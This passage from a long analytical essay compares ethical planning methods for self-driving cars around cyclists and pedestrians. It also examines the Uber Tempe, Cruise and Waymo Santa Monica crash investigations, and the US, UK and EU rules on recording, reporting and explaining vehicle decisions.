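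In the cyclist's case, a company could write a domain for following bicycles on roads with a solid line. There it might rank her safety above obeying the law, and obeying the law above avoiding delay. It might also require the car to consult a remote operator after two minutes. The operator might not answer in time, so Rakow and colleagues' design estimates the last moment at which an answer would be useful and includes a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives.

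The two-minute limit and the confidence levels are again choices that affect the cyclist. In the motorway example, the person in the car sets the tolerance for delay. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that saving fuel could matter less when the passenger has an important meeting. A passenger in a hurry can reasonably choose to use a little more fuel, but should not be able to reduce the room a cyclist gets.

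Rakow and colleagues have not tested a car that works like this. They also leave open how often a car may set a value aside before it no longer counts as upholding that value.

### Planning that distributes risk

When several paths satisfy all the rules, the planner still has to choose one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that compares how each path distributes risk among the people on the road. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to each person by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do, rated from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on the masses and speeds of those involved and the angle of the collision, with one formula for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. It ignores age and sex. A person's risk from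 a path is the highest value it reaches at any moment.

The planner then removes any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate this with a car behind some cyclists, which stays there because overtaking would be too risky. For the remaining paths, it adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress and picks the cheapest. The risk part of the sum is:

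risk cost = B × average risk + E × average difference in risk + M × worst possible harm − B × responsibility

B, E and M are weights. The average risk reflects the utilitarian aim of minimising risk overall, and the average difference penalises paths that put some people at much more risk than others. The worst possible harm does not depend on probability and comes from Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The responsibility term gives less weight, but never zero weight, to the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

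These aims can conflict. Suppose, for example, that only the cyclist and the passenger are at risk, the average and the difference each have a weight of 1, and the other two terms are left out. The risks are in invented units.

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Near the far verge, slowly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
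| Near the far verge, fast | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The planner takes the slow path near the verge, which lowers the cyclist's risk by exposing the passenger to some. If the weight on the difference fell below one eighth, it would drive close to the cyclist instead. More worryingly, if the slow path were unavailable, the planner would choose the third path over the first because it treats both people equally, even though it is worse for both. The terms left out of the example or the limit on acceptable risk might prevent this, but only with suitable values.

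Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not account for risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, those for pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was about the same.

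The simulated accidents gave less clear results. Geisslinger and colleagues say they broadly confirm the finding, but total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The other road users also followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the planner shifts estimated risk than that it prevents injuries. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to set the weights and the maximum risk, which would still require agreement among the people who disagreed at the start.

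### Risk as the cyclist sees it

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner assesses risk only from the car's perspective. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may have data showing that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know that.

They say the earlier planner also doesn't account for differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This criticism seems unfair, since the planner estimates each person's harm separately and has a specific formula for cyclists. But they are right that it doesn't account for other people's uncertainty about what the car will do next.

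Their planner can minimise the car's collision risk from its own perspective, from that of other road users, or as an average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, using the average instead of the car's perspective alone reduced the risk cost for other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. Considering only the other road users' perspective gave the worst overall result, because the car took on too much risk. The car drove more assertively when other road users could predict its behaviour well, and more cautiously when they couldn't.

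This comes closer to felt safety than the other planners, since a cyclist who can't tell what a car will do has good reason to be nervous. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high, because good models of it don't yet exist. The scenarios involved junctions, merging and motorway traffic, so the percentages may not hold for overtaking a bicycle.

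### A theory for emergencies

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), presents a method called Ethical Valence Theory. Each road user has a claim on the car not to harm them, and the claim is stronger the more a collision would hurt them. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find protecting that kind of person. A moral profile determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else. A "risk-averse altruist" car protects the person with the highest valence unless this would seriously endanger its passengers. A "threshold egoist" car protects its passengers unless this would seriously endanger someone with a higher valence.

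In a worked example, a car can hit a young pedestrian, an oncoming car or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence. At 54 km/h, sparing the pedestrian would seriously endanger the passengers, so the altruist car runs the pedestrian over, while the egoist car hits the wall. At 27 km/h, hitting the wall no longer seriously endangers the passengers, so the altruist car hits it. Hitting the pedestrian also falls below the threshold for serious danger, so the egoist car does that instead. Someone who chose a profile by its name might be horrified by how the car behaved at 54 km/h.

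In this example the valences depend partly on age, which would conflict with Germany's rule against weighing lives by personal characteristics. Evans and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that valences could instead depend only on the type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian.

The method would never set a passing distance, because it runs only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. If the car can safely and legally stay behind the cyclist, its ordinary planner continues to control it.

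According to Suryana and colleagues, an earlier planner by Thornton and colleagues started from duties. A duty has an advantage for the cyclist because an engineer can program it as a limit that no time saving can outweigh.

### Scoring a path against people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues, who had also interviewed specialists about overtaking a cyclist, developed a way to score a car's possible paths. The method is meant to test whether the car's behaviour responds to people's reasons, as the tracking condition requires. At every moment, a formula scores from 0 to 1 how well a path serves each person's reason. The method averages each person's scores over the whole path, combines these averages using a weight for each person, and multiplies the result by a balance factor that penalises unequal weights.

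Suryana and colleagues tried their approach on a simulated rural road with two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, and a cyclist riding at 5 km/h. A policymaker wanted the car to keep to its lane, its driver wanted to avoid delay, and the cyclist wanted distance from the car and not to have it behind her for long. The car could pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. They say this result shows a tension and should not be read as endorsing breaking the law.

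The ranking depends heavily on the formulas. Because the method averages scores over time, a brief fright barely lowers the cyclist's score. If a path lasts 20 seconds and her score drops from 1 to 0 for one second, her average is 0.95. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner uses the worst moment instead, which works much better for judging a close pass.

The cyclist's score also falls very slowly as the car gets closer. If she wants 1.5 metres and the car leaves half a metre, the formula gives 0.82 at that moment, provided the car hasn't been following her for long. If the car touches her, the score is 0.74. Other software would presumably prevent a collision, but a formula that barely distinguishes a frightening pass from a comfortable one can't represent her reasons properly.

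The balance factor does not help the cyclist either. Suryana and colleagues introduced it so that nobody's reasons would be ignored, but it depends on the weights and not on the path, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. If the company gave the cyclist a weight of 0.01, every path would get a low score, but the same path would win as without the balance factor.

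### Can an end-to-end model carry a requirement?

In a planner with explicit rules, an engineer can store the minimum distance as a limit and record which norm and value it serves. An end-to-end model has no obvious place for either. Its developers can still train it to leave room, by penalising paths that come within 1.5 metres of a cyclist or by removing recordings of drivers who passed too closely. If this works, leaving enough room becomes part of how the network drives. But training produces a tendency rather than a fixed limit, and nobody can be sure the tendency will hold on roads unlike those in the training data.

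The company can also check the network's output. A Glass Box needs only inputs and outputs, and Suryana and colleagues say their scoring would also work on paths from end-to-end models. They suggest that a regulator could use the scoring without seeing the source code. If the company checks each path before the car follows it, it can prevent the car from passing too closely instead of finding out after the trip. For example, a filter that rejects every path with a gap of less than 1.5 metres would enforce that minimum even if the network had never learned it.

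Such a filter needs a safe alternative when it rejects a path, and it needs accurate data on the cyclist's position. If it gets her position from the same faulty camera as the network, it will approve the same dangerous pass. It must enforce the margin for error and the rule for narrow roads as well as the basic passing distance.

With a good filter, the vehicle as a whole meets the requirement even if the network alone does not. The filter also makes some decisions easier to explain. If it rejects a close pass and the car stays behind, an engineer can trace the decision from the log to the requirement, and from there to the norm and the value. But when the network itself chooses to stay behind and the filter only approves, that choice is as hard to explain as it would be without the filter.

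### When the number replaces the value

A serious objection to this whole procedure is that a gap is easier to measure than safety. Once a company judges its cars by whether they leave cyclists 1.5 metres, it has a reason to increase the share that do and little reason to improve anything else. Its cars might leave exactly 1.5 metres while speeding through puddles next to cyclists. The company could also report that 99.9% of passes met the requirement while cyclists were giving up riding on the road, which would leave fewer passes in which its cars could fail.

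These methods can produce requirements that a company could meet without serving the value behind them. Aler Tubella and colleagues want requirements that an inspector can check quickly and cheaply, which favours measuring passing distance over measuring cyclists' fear. They acknowledge that meeting the requirements only approximates compliance with the value. Rakow and colleagues suggest that a car might count as respecting the environment if it puts environmental concerns ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance it travels. A company could meet a similar target for cyclists' comfort by giving them plenty of space on wide, empty roads, where this is easy, and passing closely everywhere else.

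Dropping the numbers would be worse. If the company promised only to leave "enough room", it could claim to have kept its promise however closely its car passed the cyclist. It can keep the number and still let people challenge whether meeting it is enough for safety. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) lists value-laden terms that still need technical specification. A company could publish a similar list for its own cars, with its interpretation of each term, so that reviewers would know what to question.

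Suppose a cyclist reports that a car frightened her, but the car's log contains only distances and speeds, and both look normal. In Rakow and colleagues' approach, developers would record other conditions, such as lighting and standing water, until they could explain complaints like hers. They could then change the car's beliefs by teaching it to recognise signs of discomfort, its capabilities by disabling close passes, or its goals by giving less priority to travel time. Rakow and colleagues think any one of these changes could be enough to remove the conflict.

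Review can't resolve every disagreement, and Townsend and colleagues warn that further discussion may reveal deeper ones. It also tends to miss people who don't complain. A neighbour who gave up cycling because of close passes has no new incidents to report, and if the company judged its cars by the number of complaints, it would be relying on another proxy for safety. Reviewers therefore need evidence from outside the data the company uses to tune its cars, such as interviews with people who have stopped cycling or a count of children riding to school. If that count halves while the cars still leave 1.5 metres when passing cyclists, reviewers should find out why before accepting that the requirement protects anyone.

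## Accounting for decisions after a crash

After a serious crash, officials can demand the data behind a company's explanation, which a cyclist complaining about a close pass usually just has to accept. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls.

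### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had turned into a self-driving test vehicle hit her at 39 miles an hour, and she died. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber gave investigators the recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

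| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
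| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her label, it ignored the positions it had already recorded for her, so it had no evidence that she was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would keep to its lane.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking too abruptly. It had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down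 gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests how much each design choice mattered. When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. It could have stopped in time if the software had identified by then that she was crossing. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away, and braking immediately within those limits would only have cut the impact speed to about 35 mph. The Tempe police estimated that the car could brake harder than Uber allowed. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop if the brakes had taken effect instantly. Since real brakes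 take a moment, the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

The car reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, but its failure to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle and its loss of her tracking history were both technical faults. Neither fault made anyone safer or saved anyone time, and Uber later changed the software to keep tracking history.

The one-second delay reflected a judgement about acceptable risk. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason, which can also hurt people. The delay reduced that danger but increased the danger to anyone who really was in front of the car. Uber's decision not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable is harder to defend, because a slower impact is better for the person the car hits. Uber changed this too after the crash.

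According to the NTSB, the design also did not account for jaywalkers. This gap in the specification amounts to a view about whose mistakes a car has to allow for. Herzberg was breaking Arizona law by crossing there, and the NTSB found drugs in her blood that may have affected her judgement. But people do cross roads in the wrong place, and a careful driver allows for that.

Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. That explains why Uber switched off Volvo's system, but not why it chose to test the car on public roads without an equally good replacement. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under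 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was therefore the only person criminally punished, although others had chosen to rely on her to make up for the software's weaknesses.

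Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This counterfactual explanation of the crash is useful if true, but it doesn't show why Uber had considered the earlier version good enough for public roads.

### What Cruise's car did and what Cruise said

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived with serious injuries.

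The engineering firm Exponent investigated the car's part in the crash. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position. According to Fortune (2024), the software labelled the crash a side collision, and the car started to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

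Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible because it clears the lane, so the car applied a reasonable rule to the wrong kind of crash. But the rule also involved a judgement about what to do under uncertainty. Blocking a lane for a few minutes does little harm compared with driving over someone, so a company that took this seriously might have required the car to stay where it was unless the software could confirm that nobody was underneath.

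The morning after the crash, Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the company itself failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise acknowledged that this failure was one of the stated reasons. The software's mistake would have been just as bad if Cruise had disclosed the dragging, but officials could have started asking about it that day.

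Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what had gone wrong in its dealings with regulators. According to the engineer Dan Luu's notes on the firm's report, the reviewers collected about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. They found that staff had planned to show officials a video of the crash and let them see the dragging for themselves, but connection problems interfered with the video and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

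SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports the review's conclusion, but in November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. By then the chief executive had resigned and the company had dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

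Even a perfect recording needs someone to point out what matters in it before it can serve as an account of what happened. NHTSA now tells companies this explicitly when it demands information. In a request to Waymo, it required the company to include an explanation with any document that would not be clear by itself.

Remote staff may also contribute to a decision, and their part can easily go unrecorded. According to Fortune, the Cruise investigation reconstructed almost every detail of the crash but could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw that evening. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a better-documented case in Austin, Texas. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove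 past the extended stop arms. An investigator can trace the car's decision to that answer.

### A comparison with a human driver

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty robotaxi then turned left at the corner and drove up the next street at 17 mph. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and hurried across the road in front of the robotaxi. It braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

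The official accounts differ on one detail. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB places the SUV in a line of traffic. Outside a school at half past eight in the morning, either is a warning to slow down.

Five days after the crash, Waymo published *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). It says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph, which could have made a great difference to a child. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms that the car was traveling at 17 mph and braked, but gives no impact speed.

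In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects that the comparison with a human driver starts too late. He argues that a careful and competent driver would have taken extra care before any child ran out, because children do run out at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records.

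By Waymo's own figures, an attentive person driving at 10 mph, instead of the modelled driver's 17 mph, would probably have stopped before reaching the girl, even with human reactions. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes almost as much road as stopping from 10 mph (17² − 14² = 93, and 10² = 100). At 10 mph, the driver would also have covered about 40% less ground before starting to brake.

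This calculation shows that the choice of speed could matter more than how quickly the car reacts, though it does not prove that the robotaxi should have been driving at 10 mph, which was far below the speed limit. Driving 100 metres takes about nine seconds longer at 10 mph than at 17. To justify 17 mph, Waymo would have to explain why saving those seconds was worth the added risk to children outside a school. The comparison with the modelled driver can't justify that choice, because the model assumes a speed of 17 mph.

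On the narrower question of how well the car reacts, Waymo has better evidence than a single crash. Waymo (2022) described a way to model when an attentive person would respond to danger. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with such a model in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. Over 16 conflicts, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the modelled driver reduced it by 84%. The researchers work for Waymo, and they assumed in each simulation that the software was already in the dangerous situation another driver had created.

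In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model that can also represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids it in advance. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the underlying research. Four of the seven researchers work for Waymo. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so independent researchers could in principle test how a more cautious driver would have approached the Santa Monica school. They would need the positions and speeds of everyone on the street, which only Waymo and the investigators are likely to have in full.

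A company can also compare its fleet with human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because the two cities differ in which crashes count as reportable to the police. These results are good evidence for allowing the cars on the road, and the cars would probably meet Loi and colleagues' condition that a system achieve its goals well enough. But a fleet could have far fewer crashes overall and still drive too fast past schools, since roads near schools account for a small part of its mileage.

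### Records and the people who can see them

The United Nations rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, requires a car to record when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Investigators can use this record to establish whether a person or the software was driving. But it would not have shown that the software in the Tempe case kept discarding Herzberg's tracking history. The regulation covers motorway-type roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and it does not bind the United States. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026 and, if passed, could take effect around the start of 2027 at the earliest.

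American federal law relies more on reporting. Under a standing order from NHTSA, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and the most serious ones within five days. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA publishes these reports, but companies can ask it to keep parts confidential, including the description of what happened. No national rule requires companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so the public often can't calculate crash rates.

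NHTSA can also require a company to answer detailed questions. The NTSB has access to the evidence too, but US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a claim for damages, so an injured person's lawyer has to obtain the facts separately. After Tempe, the NTSB also wanted companies to do some of the explaining before a crash. It recommended requiring companies that test automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments, which had until then been voluntary, according to a letter from NHTSA (2020).

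California has stricter recording requirements. Before the public can use an autonomous vehicle there, its manufacturer must certify that the vehicle stores its sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision, and must keep the data for three years. Thirty seconds is several times the length of the whole Tempe sequence. But the statute doesn't cover the planner's options and scores, so an engineer could recover those only by replaying the sensor data through the same version of the software. The DMV publishes companies' collision reports from testing. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

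Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to learn from them, not to assign blame. They will be able to enter premises and demand information. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give misleading information about safety, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These offences are meant to deter conduct like Cruise's with the DMV. However, the Act is not yet fully in force, so investigators may have to rely on ordinary police powers for now.

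### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but not of those a car makes on the road. The right applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the Act leaves vehicles mainly to the EU's vehicle safety rules. Under those rules, a fully automated vehicle must record data about its driving, and its manufacturer must report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the people involved.

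The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. In a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must give the person an intelligible account of how it used her data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see. A cyclist could try to use this right against a robotaxi company, but legislators had decisions about identifiable people in mind. She would have to persuade a court that overtaking her was a decision about her and not just about an object in the road.

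New rules on product liability will probably be more useful. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, an injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The rules would not help someone whom a car frightened but did not injure.

### Facts, safety evidence and values

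These rules require a company to report what happened and show that its cars are safe enough, but not to justify the values behind a decision. The standards themselves reflect values: Germany bans weighing lives by personal characteristics, and Britain bases its safety principles on a careful and competent driver. But a company can comply with such standards without defending them.

NHTSA comes closest to demanding a justification in its Santa Monica investigation. The agency is asking whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school, which concerns what the car ought to have done. It told Waymo to describe how it identifies school zones, say whether its approach varies by place, and give "all reasons why the system or ODD [operational design domain] was so designed". Waymo could answer with crash statistics alone, but a full answer would have to discuss values, because it would explain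 how the company balanced children's safety against its passengers' time.

The public can't judge Waymo's answer because the spaces under the questions appear blank in the public copy of its reply. By November 2026, ten months after the crash, neither agency appeared to have published a conclusion.

### Trade secrets and a child's privacy

Waymo has legitimate reasons to keep some of its answers secret. Competitors could copy its sensor designs or training methods, and companies may tell investigators more if they know that rivals won't read it. But anyone with a speed gun can measure how fast its cars drive past a school. Publishing the reasons for that speed would help parents a great deal without giving competitors much.

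The Tempe report shows that this kind of disclosure is possible. The NTSB published Uber's braking limits, the one-second delay and the reason for it, and the rule that discarded tracking history, without printing the source code. Readers don't need programming experience to see that the delay put Herzberg at risk. Officials can also require a company to disclose its internal investigation. According to Cruise (2024), a judge at California's utilities regulator directed the company to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to a filing, and Cruise released the report to the public.

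Privacy is a better reason for withholding video. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should share its recording of the Santa Monica crash, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. But the recording also shows a nine-year-old being hit by a car, and her family may not want strangers to watch it. Waymo could show it to the family and the investigators, and publish a diagram of everyone's positions and speeds at each moment. That would protect the girl's privacy and still let outsiders check the comparison with a human driver.

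Privacy law can also protect a robotaxi company rather than the person its car hit. Under a 2015 federal law, the data in a car's crash recorder belong to the owner or lessee, so others generally need consent or a court order to obtain a motorist's data. A robotaxi's owner is usually the company, so the same law gives the company control over evidence about its own conduct. A pedestrian hit by the robotaxi has no comparable right to the data.

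Outsiders are better able to judge an incident when some of the evidence comes from outside the company. In Santa Monica, the NTSB used video from a school's surveillance camera as well as from the robotaxi. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars around its buses. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fix, which it said it had finished installing the month before. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was in place. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.
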